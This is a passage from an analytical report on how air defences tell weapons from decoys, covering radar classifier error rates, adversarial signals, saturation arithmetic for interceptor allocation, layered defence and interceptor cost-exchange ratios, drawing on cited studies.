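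Only a higher $d$ reduces both errors at once. With a $d$ of 1, a classifier that recognised 95 per cent of the weapons would flag about 30 of the 40 decoys, which is little better than shooting at everything. More accurate sensors raise $d$ by narrowing the spread of the scores. However, Weiner and Rocklin explain that warheads and decoys usually differ in mass, but the defence has to estimate mass from other quantities, and objects of the same mass don't all behave identically. Even with a perfect sensor, the scores of warheads and good decoys would therefore overlap somewhat.

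They also compare this with the easier problem of telling an echo from random noise, where radars often achieve false-alarm probabilities of one in 100 million or lower because engineers understand the statistics of noise well. They don't expect radars to come close to that with decoys, because the link between an object's physical properties and its echo is less well understood, and an attacker deliberately makes weapons and decoys look alike.

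A single accuracy figure leaves out most of this. In the example, the classifier labels 55 of 60 objects correctly, an accuracy of 92 per cent. If the attacker sends 380 decoys with the same 20 weapons, a classifier that calls everything a decoy would be 95 per cent accurate but would miss every weapon. The classifier in the example, with its error rates unchanged, would flag 19 of the weapons but also 38 decoys, so two out of three alarms would be false. A published accuracy is therefore of little use in predicting performance in a raid without both error rates and the likely mix of objects.

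### Published results from 2025 and 2026

The recent studies cover drones, birds, ships and vehicles. Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to separate drones from birds, using micro-Doppler and range profiles together. They had mobile-phone base stations in mind as the radars. Brient and colleagues, from a French university and the defence company Thales, classified range profiles and tested whether it helps to give the network the angle from which the radar saw the object. *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) works from sound instead of radar. Their main results for a single observation are:

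| Study | Data | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 237,600 simulated samples | 2 (drone, bird) | Above 98% |
| Brient and colleagues | About 185,000 measured profiles | 100 individual ships | 64% without the angle, 74% with it |
| Brient and colleagues | About 600,000 measured profiles | 93 individual ships | 74% without, 79% with |
| Brient and colleagues | Profiles derived from public radar images | 10 types of military vehicle | 89% without, 95% with |
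| *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* | Studio sound recordings | 3 drones | 99.2%, or 99.97% for a conventional neural network |

The highest scores come from the easiest conditions. The studio recordings contain one drone of each type, so a network that learned the sound of those three machines, or even of those three recording sessions, would score as well as one that had learned the types. The recordings also contain no wind, traffic or gunfire. Luo and colleagues calculated their echoes from computer models of drones and birds. This gives them a large, tidy dataset but can't show how well the network would perform with effects the models left out.

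The lower figures for ships are a closer parallel to a decoy problem than the drone and bird figures because they come from real measurements of objects that resemble one another, although nobody was trying to deceive the radar. Telling 100 individual vessels apart is harder than telling drones from birds, and the researchers chose one of the sets for its ambiguity, as its 100 ships have only 24 different lengths.

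Brient and colleagues also gave their networks several profiles of the same ship. On the ambiguous set, the best network then scored 65 per cent without the viewing angle and 97 per cent with an estimated angle. They warn against taking this improvement at face value, because the radar had recorded some ships mostly from particular directions, so a network could partly identify a ship by its angle. On the other set, which covered the angles more evenly, the best result with estimated angles was about 90 per cent.

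Several looks take time, and a crew with 97 seconds to stop a missile has little to spare. Gong, Yan and Li (2026) tried to shorten this step in *A Tracking-Free Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) Radar Methodology for Real-Time Airspace Management*. They argue that conventional recognition needs 3 to 5 seconds or more because it waits for a track, so they classify each echo in parallel with the tracking. In field trials, they report a response in under 100 milliseconds and reliable identification of vertical take-off aircraft beyond 12 kilometres. Their summary of the results gives no error rate, so it is unclear how the extra speed affects accuracy. It may reduce it, since Luo and colleagues say that separating drones from birds usually takes a longer observation than detecting them.

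Older results look similar to the new ones. *A Multiclass Acoustic Dataset and Interactive Tool for Analyzing Drone Signatures* (2025) describes an earlier radar classifier that was over 90 per cent accurate on a helicopter, a quadcopter and an artificial bird, and another that reached 94.7 per cent in simulations with different motors and viewing angles. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, includes a result of 99.51 per cent on ten classes, but warns that inconsistent test procedures make such figures hard to compare.

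To fill in the table for the invented raid, a defence needs the share of weapons its classifier recognises and the share of decoys it flags. None of these studies measured either. They show that radar echoes contain enough information to separate many kinds of object, but the results depend heavily on which objects the researchers chose.

### China's claims about decoy drones

The boldest public claim for such a system came from China in March 2026, when Xu Jin told the South China Morning Post that AI had greatly improved existing radars' performance against large numbers of drones. Xu is a chief engineer at the 38th Research Institute, which develops air-defence radars and is part of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. NextGen Defense reported that the radars combine AI with inverse synthetic aperture imaging, and that the additional views could help operators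 tell real drones from decoys with similar flight profiles.

This is technically plausible, because an image can show differences in shape that a single range profile hides, and a neural network can sort images quickly. But Xu's quoted remarks are more modest than the headlines. He described how hard it is to distinguish and fully detect large numbers of cheap drones, and the processing power needed. He called the improvement "astonishing", but also said that the technology was "not yet mature" and its results were not perfect. The article makes the claim about decoys in its own description, without quoting Xu.

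DroneXL describes the same work as an algorithm that gave an "unexpected boost" to target detection. It suggests that the algorithm may be finding patterns that conventional processing discards, but its only evidence is Xu's choice of words. Better detection would usefully reveal more of the drones in a swarm, but it could leave the crew with more tracks and no better idea of which ones are armed.

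None of these accounts gives an accuracy, a false-alarm rate or the number of weapons the system missed. They don't identify the decoys in the tests, describe the training data, or say whether the radar had to recognise a type it had never seen. They also don't report the range, the weather or how many objects were in the air. A Royal Australian Air Force briefing note repeats the claim that AI has improved the detection of swarms and decoys, hedged with "Reports from China suggest". The note adds no evidence, so it isn't independent confirmation.

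### When a decoy resembles the weapon

A classifier can fail even when its software works as intended. If a decoy and a weapon produce the same measurements, training on those measurements can't teach it to separate them, and even the best classifier can only estimate the odds that an object is a weapon. The Gerbera is an extreme case because the same drone may or may not be armed.

Balloons beside a warhead in space come close to this because they move exactly as it does. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) argues that putting interceptors into orbit would do nothing to solve the problem. If they attacked early in the midcourse phase, while the missile's payload was coasting through space, sensors would have less time to observe the objects the missile had released, and so even less information for telling them apart. The paper also repeats the old view, which CSIS disputes, that any state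 able to build a long-range missile could equip it with effective countermeasures. The point about observation time is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good the decoys are.

A different measurement might fix this kind of failure, which better training cannot do. For decoys in space, the defence can measure drag during re-entry, but by then it has little time left to fire.

### When the decoy is new

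A model may misclassify a decoy that differs clearly from every weapon if its training data included nothing like that decoy. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new wing, engine or coating on the decoy could be enough to cause it.

Luo and colleagues trained a network that was more than 98 per cent accurate on the aircraft types in its training data. When they tested it on two types that were not in that data, its accuracy fell to 66.78 per cent on one and 4.49 per cent on the other, where it labelled nearly all the samples as birds. Guessing between the two possible labels would give about 50 per cent accuracy.

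The aircraft were simulated, and two types are too few to show how often this happens. The test also used drones and birds, which are physically very different. Still, it shows that a classifier can score highly on familiar types and fail almost completely on a new one. The direction of the error matters a great deal, because a defence that mistakes a new decoy for a weapon wastes an interceptor, while one that mistakes a new weapon for a bird lets it through without firing.

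In this case, engineers can fix the problem by adding radar echoes from the new type to the training set, once the defence has recorded enough of them. Ukraine often has wreckage within hours of a raid, but the training set needs radar recordings. An attacker who changes the design every few months can also keep the training set out of date.

### When someone designs the signal against the model

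An attacker can also make a neural network give a wrong answer through small changes to its input that would not mislead a person or a conventional algorithm. Researchers first studied these adversarial examples mainly with images, and some now study them with radar signals.

In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks that recognise types of radar jamming. Real data from military engagements are secret, so they simulated ten types of jamming, with 1,000 examples of each. Nine different networks each labelled more than 98 per cent of the unaltered test signals correctly. On signals altered to mislead them, the networks were wrong 67 per cent of the time on average.

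The attacker in this study could not see the target network's structure or parameters, but he knew the form of its input and could prepare the signals on a substitute network. This probably still assumes more knowledge of a secret radar than an enemy would have. An attacker in war would have to find out whether the radar used a neural network, what data went into it, and whether the deception had worked.

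For the 67 per cent figure, Xing and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, including the confusion of one type of jamming with another. They didn't test a classifier that separates weapons from decoys, or measure how often an attacker could obtain one particular wrong label. Their tests of the effects of noise, timing errors and the radar's receiver were simulations too. The result is good evidence that high accuracy on ordinary signals gives little protection against signals designed to fool the classifier, but weak evidence about what would happen to a fielded air defence.

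Neither this study nor any other source discussed here documents a battlefield case in which a signal designed against a learned model fooled an air defence. The closest is a claim from a Chinese military magazine, quoted by the South China Morning Post and repeated in The Defense Post's *Beijing's False Radar Signals Trick Foreign Spy Plane Over South China Sea*, that a foreign aircraft chased false radar targets, one of which looked like a large warship. The account doesn't name the aircraft's country, gives few details of the operation, and describes ordinary radar deception with no mention of a learned classifier. The lack of a documented case is not strong evidence that it has never happened, because a military whose classifier had failed in this way would have good reason to keep quiet.

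### Adding other sensors

If radar alone can't tell two objects apart, another kind of sensor may be able to. A camera shows shape and markings by day and in clear weather. An infrared sensor picks up the heat of an engine, and in space it can track how an object's temperature changes, which depends partly on its mass. Microphones can identify an engine by its sound, though only at short range and with a delay, since sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre. Radio receivers can detect a drone's link to its operator, if it has one.

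The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the defence combines the results. Suppose that the invented raid also faces a camera that, like the radar, recognises 95 per cent of weapons and flags 10 per cent of decoys, and that its errors are unrelated to the radar's. If the defence fires when either sensor indicates a weapon, it misses an average of only 0.05 weapons but fires at 7.6 decoys. If it fires only when both do, it fires at an average of 0.4 decoys but misses almost two weapons. Switching between these rules mostly trades one error for the other, much as changing the threshold does.

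Adding the two scores before applying a threshold works much better. Under the same assumptions, $d$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, from 2.9 to 4.1. The defence could then recognise 99 per cent of the weapons while flagging between one and two decoys, compared with 11 for the radar alone. Adding the scores lets a clear result from one sensor outweigh a narrow miss from the other, which is impossible if each sensor reports only yes or no.

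The calculation's weakest assumption is that the errors are unrelated. Weiner and Rocklin assume this when they calculate that two layers of defence that each let through 10 per cent of warheads would together let through only 1 per cent. In practice, a decoy with the outline of a Shahed may fool the camera for the same reason that it fools the radar. If both sensors made exactly the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. A sensor that responds to something else, such as engine heat, is therefore more useful than another that responds to shape, even if it is less accurate by itself. The sensors must also be measuring the same object, which is difficult to guarantee when dozens of drones fly close together.

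### Recognising false returns

Other methods deal with false echoes, which come from a transmitter instead of an object. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) divides these methods into prevention, detection and mitigation. Prevention makes the radar's signal harder to copy usefully, for instance by varying its pulses. Detection warns the crew that some returns are false and may identify the type of deception. Mitigation reduces the effect of false returns on the radar picture.

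Much of the work on detection uses several receivers in different places, whose measurements should all agree on a real drone's position. A false echo may look right to one receiver but inconsistent to another some kilometres away. A single radar can also check whether its own measurements agree. If an object's distance shrinks by 200 metres per second but its Doppler shift indicates 150, either a measurement is wrong or the echo may be false.

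These checks are not conclusive either. Calatrava and colleagues note that deception and the defences against it each advance in response to the other, and that false targets can now imitate the small motions of real parts. This limits the earlier argument about propulsion. Mass and engines are expensive to imitate in a physical decoy, but a false echo has neither, so micro-Doppler alone cannot prove that an aircraft is there. None of these methods work against a plywood drone, because it is a real object in a real position and passes every test for false returns.

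### The "unknown" label

An ordinary classifier assigns a new kind of object to whichever of the classes it was trained on fits best. Open-set recognition adds an "unknown" class. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines the goal as identifying members of the known classes correctly and assigning everything else to "unknown".

*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a model that detects unknown types of drone from their radio signals. The model turns each signal into a point in an abstract space, where signals from the same type of drone form a cluster. It then calculates the distance from a new signal to each cluster, adjusted for the cluster's shape. Each cluster's limit is the average distance of its members plus three standard deviations, which should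 include about 99.7 per cent of them. If a new signal lies beyond the limit of its nearest cluster, the model labels it unknown and stores it. The model later groups the stored signals so that a new type of drone can become its own class.

Rejecting objects as unknown works best when they resemble nothing in the training data, but decoys are usually meant to resemble weapons. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied this problem in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, using photographs of subjects including birds and aircraft. An object close to a known class can receive that class's label with high confidence, so a stricter confidence threshold doesn't remove it. Their method separately checks whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class to accept the object, and it substantially reduced such errors in their tests. The same gain can't be assumed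 for radar echoes, which contain far less detail than photographs.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that images designed to deceive a model can also get high confidence scores even though they belong to no known class. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) notes that researchers test most of these methods on the same receiver that supplied the training data, or under similar conditions. Each receiver distorts signals slightly differently, which can shift the clusters and the confidence values, so limits that worked on one receiver may be unreliable on another. An army with hundreds of sensors of different ages would have to check the limits on each one.

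Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* describes a product DroneShield already sells, which creates a new signature for an unfamiliar radio signal and gives it a confidence level. The article cautions that an unfamiliar signal is not necessarily hostile, because it may come from equipment unrelated to drones.

An "unknown" label doesn't mean that an object is harmless. In the invented raid, one object in three is a weapon. If the label carries no other information, an unknown object also has a one-in-three chance of being armed, well above the 10 per cent at which firing was worthwhile in the earlier example. A crew with a full magazine and no time for another look should therefore shoot at it. The label is most useful when there is time to turn a camera towards the object, and after the raid, when engineers can use the stored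 signals to train the classifier to recognise the new type.

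## How many false targets does it take to saturate a defence?

The number of decoys needed depends on how the defence fires as well as on how many interceptors it has. Suppose 20 weapons fly towards a defence with 60 interceptors, and it cannot tell decoys from weapons. If it fires two interceptors at every object, it can cover the weapons and ten decoys, and the eleventh decoy saturates it. If it fires one at each, it can cover 40 decoys, but more of the weapons it engages get through. If it fires once, checks, and fires again only at what is still flying, it can cover about 30 decoys.

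### A model of leakers

Let $p$ be the chance that one interceptor stops its target. If shots succeed or fail independently, $s$ interceptors all miss with probability $(1-p)^s$. Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, use this as the chance that a threat leaks through. If $W$ weapons arrive and the defence engages a share $f$ of them, the expected number of leakers is

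$$L = W\left[1 - f\left(1-(1-p)^s\right)\right]$$

A weapon that the defence never engages gets through for certain, so a low $f$ does damage that a better interceptor cannot repair.

Decoys enter the model through $f$. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, counts the apparent weapons in a raid. If the classifier labels a share $P_W$ of the weapons and a share $P_D$ of the $D$ decoys as weapons, the defence has to deal with

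$$N = P_W W + P_D D$$

objects. With no discrimination at all, both shares are 1 and $N$ is everything in the sky. The share of weapons engaged is then

$$f = P_W \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{M}{sN},\ \frac{CR}{N}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of interceptors in the magazine, $C$ the number of fire channels, and $R$ the number of engagements each channel can complete before the raid arrives. Whichever limit is tightest sets the result.

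A defence can run out of time before it runs out of interceptors. If it has five fire channels, each engagement takes 30 seconds and targets stay within reach for four minutes, each channel can complete eight engagements, or 40 in all. Against a raid of 20 weapons and 40 decoys that look alike, the defence never engages a third of the objects, and on average 6.7 weapons get through however many interceptors it has. Against ballistic missiles that arrive 97 seconds after the first radar echo, each channel has time for at most three engagements, or 15 in all, so 20 missiles would saturate the defence without any decoys.

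*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the time limit as a maximum number of interceptors, which is the number a defence can fire per round multiplied by the number of rounds before its deadline. Firing faster does not always help. Wilkening points out that a fire-control radar has to track and communicate with every interceptor in flight, so $p$ may fall when there are many. He treats four interceptors per target as a reasonable upper limit.

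### Sixty interceptors against 20 weapons

This example isolates the effect of magazine size by assuming that the defence has enough channels and time to fire all 60 interceptors in a single salvo, with $p = 0.8$. Designers in the 1990s hoped for 0.80 to 0.85, according to Wilkening. Without decoys, firing two interceptors at each weapon uses 40 interceptors and lets an average of 0.8 weapons through.

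Now add 40 decoys that the defence can't tell apart from the weapons. Two shots at each object would take 120 interceptors, so the defence covers only half the objects and leaves 10.4 leakers. One shot each covers all of them and leaves 4. The decoys have made the better firing rule the worse one. The last column of the table shows what happens if the defence spreads all 60 interceptors as evenly as it can:

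| Decoys | Leakers, two shots per object until the magazine is empty | Leakers, one shot per object | Leakers, all 60 spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 10.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 15.2 | 12 | 12 |

Firing two interceptors at each object works better than firing one if there are up to 16 decoys, and worse if there are more. A first interceptor stops its target 80 per cent of the time. A second adds only 16 percentage points, because it matters only if the first misses, so an interceptor is five times as useful against an object that nobody has fired at.

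Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that spreading interceptors evenly is the best assignment when all the threats are identical and the defence fires everything in one salvo. The key step in the proof is that if one object has at least two more interceptors assigned to it than another, moving one across always lowers the expected number of misses. Hong does not include decoys, but the result carries over if they are indistinguishable from weapons and equally easy to hit, since every object is then equally likely to be a weapon.

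An even spread needs coordination. Hong compares it with random assignment, which is roughly what happens when interceptor teams pick targets without knowing each other's choices. With 21 interceptors, ten threats and $p = 0.8$, the even spread misses 3.7 per cent of the threats and random assignment misses 17.4 per cent. In the raid with 40 decoys, random assignment would leave 8.9 leakers instead of 4. With a shared list of who is firing at what, the defence would stop almost five more weapons without any additional interceptors.

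With more than 40 decoys, the defence has too few interceptors to fire one at every object. The 60 interceptors stop 48 objects on average, and the share of those that are weapons falls as the number of decoys grows. Atkinson and Kress prove that when the defender is certain to run out of interceptors, it stops the most threats by never firing more than one at a time at any of them, because each hit then stops a different object.

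These calculations depend only on the ratios between weapons, decoys and interceptors, so a raid of 100 weapons and 200 decoys against 300 interceptors gives the same percentages. That raid is closer to the scale of the war in Ukraine, where CSIS's *The New Salvo War* put the average large Russian wave in 2025 at nearly 300 drones and missiles.

### What an imperfect classifier is worth

At its middle setting, the classifier in the previous section's example flags 19 of the weapons and 4 of the decoys. Firing two interceptors at each flagged object takes 46. The one weapon it missed gets through, along with 4 per cent of the other 19, for a total of about 1.8 leakers.

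Without a classifier, the defence would need 102 interceptors to get the same result: one for each of the 60 objects and a second for 42 of them. The classifier therefore saves 56 interceptors, even though it lets one weapon in twenty pass without a shot. The benefit depends on the number of decoys. With only ten, the defence could fire two shots at every object and leave 0.8 leakers, so trusting the classifier would give a worse result than ignoring it.

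A defence with interceptors to spare should lower its classifier's threshold before it fires third shots, because extra shots cannot stop a weapon the classifier has missed. At the high setting in the earlier table, the classifier misses 3.8 weapons. Three shots at each of the 17 flagged objects would use 51 interceptors and still leave 3.9 leakers, hardly better than firing once at everything. At the low setting, it misses only 0.2 weapons but flags 31 objects. The magazine holds enough interceptors to fire twice at almost all of them, which leaves about 1.2 leakers.

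Wilkening describes this limit by calling a wrong label a "common mode failure", one that affects every shot at a target. His goal for the defence is an 80 per cent chance that none of ten warheads gets through, which is stricter than keeping the average number that get through low. To meet it, the defence must detect, track and correctly classify each warhead at least 97.8 per cent of the time, however good or numerous its interceptors are.

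For nuclear weapons, the stricter goal of stopping every weapon is the right one, and the defence in the example does much worse by that standard. If all errors are independent, it has about a 44 per cent chance of stopping all 20 weapons when there are no decoys and it fires twice at each weapon. With 40 decoys and the classifier at its middle setting, the chance is about 16 per cent. With 40 decoys, no classifier and one shot at each target, it is about 1 per cent.

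A classifier can also become saturated. Suppose the sensors have time to examine only 30 of the 60 objects, with weapons and decoys in the usual proportion. The defence fires twice at each object it flags and once at each of the 30 unexamined objects. This uses 53 interceptors and leaves about 2.9 leakers instead of 1.8. Weiner and Rocklin recommend using a crude but fast sensor to sort out the obvious cases first, leaving the doubtful ones for the precise sensor. In their example, with one warhead and ten decoys, the precise sensor has time for only three objects. When interceptors are scarce, the two sensors together perform far better than either alone.

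They also find that a defence does better if it can examine the whole raid before firing. It can then shoot at the most weapon-like objects until its interceptors run out, without needing a threshold. If it has to judge each object as it arrives, it risks firing an interceptor at a fairly convincing decoy just before a real weapon appears. But waiting for the whole raid uses up time when the defence could have been firing.

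More decoys are not always better for the attacker. Weiner and Rocklin consider an attack of up to ten warheads, in which the attacker can replace any warhead with ten decoys. Against eight perfect interceptors, the most damaging attack contains no decoys, because ten warheads already outnumber the interceptors. Against ten or twelve interceptors, the attacker does more damage by replacing some of the warheads. In a later example with two layers of defence, decoys again give the attacker no advantage once the defence has good discrimination and more than about 1.6 interceptors in its first layer for every warhead the attacker could have sent. The attacker would be giving up warheads to carry decoys that the defence mostly recognises.

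### Firing again after checking the result

The calculations so far assume that the defence fires all its interceptors for an object at once. It can instead fire one, check whether the target is still flying, and fire another only if necessary, which specialists call shoot-look-shoot. This uses fewer interceptors for the same chance of stopping the target. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) gives that chance as $p + (1-p)p + \dots$, which is 0.96 for two attempts with $p = 0.8$, whether or not the defence checks between them. Against 20 weapons without decoys, the first round uses 20 interceptors and the second about 4, so the defence uses about 24 instead of 40 and still lets through an average of 0.8 weapons.

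If decoys are as easy to destroy as weapons, two rounds use an average of 1.2 interceptors per object. Sixty interceptors can therefore cover 50 objects, hence the figure of about 30 decoys. With 40 decoys, the first round uses all 60 interceptors, leaving none for a second round after checking, and the defence is back to 4 leakers.

The classifier and the check work well together. Two rounds at the middle threshold use 28 interceptors instead of 46 and still leave 1.8 leakers. If the crew lowers the threshold and uses some of the saved interceptors, it engages 31 objects, fires about 37 interceptors and leaves 1.0 leakers.

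Atkinson and Kress work out how best to divide a fixed number of shots between rounds. With three interceptors available for each target and $p = 0.8$, the average number fired is:

| Sequence | Average fired per target | Chance that the weapon leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Three at once | 3 | 0.8% |
| Two, then one | 2.04 | 0.8% |
| One, then two | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| One, then one, then one | 1.24 | 0.8% |

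They prove that in the most efficient sequence, no salvo is smaller than the one before it, because the defence may not need the later salvos. In their numerical examples, the first chance to check brings a large gain and the second a much smaller one. They suggest that sensors that allow one look are worth paying for, but further looks might not be.

Even one look may take too long. If an interceptor flies for 30 seconds and the sensors need another 10 to confirm the result, two rounds of firing and checking take 80 seconds. A missile that arrives in 97 seconds then leaves 17 for detection, tracking, classification and the decision to fire. This also assumes that each missile has a free fire channel, since a channel that has to serve several targets in turn will run out of time.

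Waiting also shrinks the area a site can protect, because the second interceptor has less time to fly. Wilkening wrote that a single site could not cover the continental United States this way. It would typically take four to nine sites, each with its own interceptors in case the attacker concentrated on one site. He concluded that shoot-look-shoot did not seem more effective for a small national defence.

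Decoys can also weaken the method if they are harder to destroy than warheads, because more of them survive the first round and attract a second shot. In Wilkening's example, an interceptor is only a third as likely to destroy a decoy as a warhead. With that ratio and 30 decoys in the raid of 20 weapons, 26 objects would survive the first round, and the defence would have ten interceptors left for them. The average number of leakers would rise from 0.8 to about 2.8.

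Atkinson and Kress assume that the defence always knows whether an interceptor has destroyed its target, which makes their results optimistic. If sensors reported one in ten surviving weapons as destroyed, two rounds against 20 weapons would leave 1.1 leakers instead of 0.8. If sensors reported destroyed weapons as surviving, the defence would waste interceptors on wreckage.

### Layered defence

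A layered defence engages the raid in successive zones, each with its own interceptors and ideally its own sensors. Wilkening calculates that two layers that each destroy 97 per cent of warheads would together destroy about 99.9 per cent, if the layers fail independently.

The benefit is especially large when the classifier makes mistakes, because a second layer can classify the objects again. Suppose an outer layer fires once at each of the 23 flagged objects in the raid. On average, 4.8 weapons get past it, including 1 that the classifier missed and 3.8 that the interceptors did not stop. An inner layer with different sensors but the same error rates then fires two interceptors at each object it flags. The two layers together use about 40 interceptors and leave 0.4 leakers, compared with 46 interceptors and 1.8 leakers for the single layer.

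If the inner layer's classifier repeats the outer layer's mistakes, a missed weapon gets through both and the average is about 1.2. In one of Wilkening's examples, a defence of cities against 100 warheads, failures common to the layers had to stay below roughly 0.1 per cent for the results to hold. He added that there are few ways to test this under realistic wartime conditions.

Weiner and Rocklin calculate that the second layer does not need to discriminate as well on its own if it receives the first layer's measurements. Sending only the measurements of objects that the first layer labels as warheads works nearly as well as sending them all, and needs much less communication.

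Each layer also faces a different decoy problem. *Space-based Missile Defense* reviews proposals to attack long-range missiles while their motors are still burning, before they have released any decoys. Destroying a missile then removes all its warheads and decoys. But the motors burn for only a few minutes and satellites keep moving, so a constant defence needs many interceptors in space. Near the end of the flight, the atmosphere strips away simple light decoys between about 100 and 80 kilometres up, according to Wilkening. A warhead descending at 3 kilometres per second covers the remaining 80 kilometres in less than half a minute. In his two-layer example, the lower layer has no time to check and fire again, so it has to fire all its shots at once.

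### How the assumptions bias the result

The value of $p$ is the most doubtful number in the example. Wilkening cites the Patriot missiles of the 1991 Gulf War, whose chance of a kill was apparently between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly lower. With $p = 0.25$, firing all 60 interceptors at 20 weapons without decoys would leave 8.4 leakers, compared with 0.2 at $p = 0.8$. Adding the 40 decoys would raise the 8.4 to 15. The Patriots of 1991 are old, and their low kill rate was partly due to Iraqi missiles breaking up and swerving unintentionally, but it shows how far a wartime figure can fall below the designers' estimate.

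Assuming that shots are independent overstates the value of a second shot. Suppose that $p$ is still 0.8 on average, but that 5 per cent of the weapons are immune to this type of interceptor, perhaps because of a fault in the interceptor's software. Two shots at each weapon, without decoys, would then leave 1.5 leakers instead of 0.8, while the result for one shot each would not change. Dependence between shots is therefore another reason to spread fire widely, or to use a different kind of interceptor for the second shot.

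Assuming that all the objects arrive at once biases the result in both directions. If they arrive over several hours, each fire channel can engage more of them, so the model underestimates what the channels can handle. But the crew then doesn't know how many objects are still to come, and the order of arrival matters. The figure of 10.4 leakers applies only if weapons and decoys arrive thoroughly mixed. If the decoys came first and the crew fired twice at each object, it would use its last interceptor on the thirtieth decoy and all 20 weapons would get through. Firing once at each object would still let 4 weapons through.

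The model treats all targets as equal, but one ballistic missile usually does far more damage than one small drone. A defence that can recognise the most dangerous weapons and fire more interceptors at them will therefore suffer less damage than would be expected from the number of leakers. The model also treats all interceptors as equal, which makes it too optimistic. CSIS notes that mixed raids force Ukrainian commanders to divide limited interceptors among several types of threat. Some targets are also harder to hit than others. Chen and colleagues find that spreading fire evenly remains a sensible rule when the defence does not know which targets are harder to hit, although it can do better when it knows.

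Errors by the classifier are probably related as well, since weapons of the same model produce similar measurements. In the extreme case, it recognises all 20 weapons in 95 raids out of 100 and none in the other five. The average with two shots each is still about 1.8 leakers, and the chance of stopping every weapon rises from 16 to 42 per cent. But in one raid out of 20, the defence fires at none of the weapons and they all get through. If the decoys are also alike, and the classifier mistakes either all 40 or none for weapons, the average rises to about 2.1 leakers, even if the crew switches to one shot each when it sees 60 apparent weapons.

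## Do interceptor costs favour the attacker?

When a defence fires missiles at drones, it usually spends far more than the attacker did. Interceptor drones have reversed this for armed drones such as the Shahed, but the simplest decoys still cost less than almost anything flown to stop them. When deciding whether to fire, a crew has to consider what the object might destroy and what else the interceptor might be needed for, as well as prices.

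### What each side pays

American missile prices come from budget documents and change from year to year. Prices for Russian and Iranian drones are outside estimates, which often don't specify whether they include imported parts or the cost of the factory. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 study of American munitions by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, gives prices for two air-to-air missiles, the short-range AIM-9X and the longer-range AMRAAM. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* takes its Patriot and THAAD prices from Newsweek. The table also includes two ship-launched missiles, the SM-3, used against ballistic missiles, and the SM-6, used mainly against aircraft and cruise missiles.

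| Item | Approximate cost | Source and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple decoy drone | $2,000–3,000 | Outside estimates; those for the Gerbera go up to about $10,000 |
| Shahed-type attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | Outside estimates, some of them higher; CSIS gives $35,000 for an American copy |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 | Ukrainian figures |
| Gun | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars per engagement | Rough estimate for ammunition only |
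| Laser | About $13 per shot | British Ministry of Defence, without the cost of the laser |
| AIM-9X | $447,000 | CSIS |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 million | CSIS |
| Patriot | $3–4 million | Gulf News; the newest version is at the upper end |
| SM-6 | $4–5 million | US budget documents of recent years |
| THAAD | Up to $12 million | Gulf News; some budget figures are nearer $13 million |
| SM-3 | $10–14 million, or about $28 million for the latest version | US budget documents of recent years |

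The price of the American copy of the Shahed comes from a buyer, so it is a useful check on the estimates for the original. The comparison is inexact because the copy's warhead weighs only 40 pounds (18 kilograms) and American labour is more expensive. The calculations below use $35,000 for an attack drone and $2,500 for a decoy.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an object divided by what the attacker spent on it. A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more. The ratios below are based on the assumptions that one interceptor is always enough and that a ballistic missile costs $2 million, a round number used only for illustration.

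| Interceptor | Against a $2,500 decoy | Against a $35,000 attack drone | Against a $2 million ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone, $4,000 | 1.6 | 0.11 | – |
| AIM-9X, $447,000 | 179 | 13 | – |
| AMRAAM, $1.03 million | 412 | 29 | – |
| Patriot, $4 million | 1,600 | 114 | 2 |
| THAAD, $12 million | – | – | 6 |
| SM-3, latest version, $28 million | – | – | 14 |

Misses make all of these cost ratios worse for the defender. If each shot has an 80 per cent chance of success and the defence keeps firing until it hits, it uses an average of 1.25 interceptors per object, which raises every ratio by a quarter.

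A rich defender can spend more on interceptors than the attacker spends on decoys for a long time, if factories can replace the interceptors fast enough. Thirty decoys a night, roughly the "dozens" that Russia has reportedly been sending into Ukraine, would be about 11,000 a year. Lockheed Martin makes around 600 to 650 of the latest Patriot interceptors a year for all customers, so even a defender with unlimited money could not fire one at each decoy.

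### When an interceptor is worth firing

The ratio of interceptor cost to target cost does not by itself show whether firing is a good decision. If a crew sends a $5,000 interceptor drone after a $35,000 attack drone that was going to crash in an empty field, the ratio is only 0.14, but the crew has wasted $5,000. If another crew fires a $4 million Patriot at a $2 million missile heading for a power station, the ratio is 2, but the shot is justified if it has an 80 per cent chance of preventing $100 million in damage, because that chance is worth $80 million.

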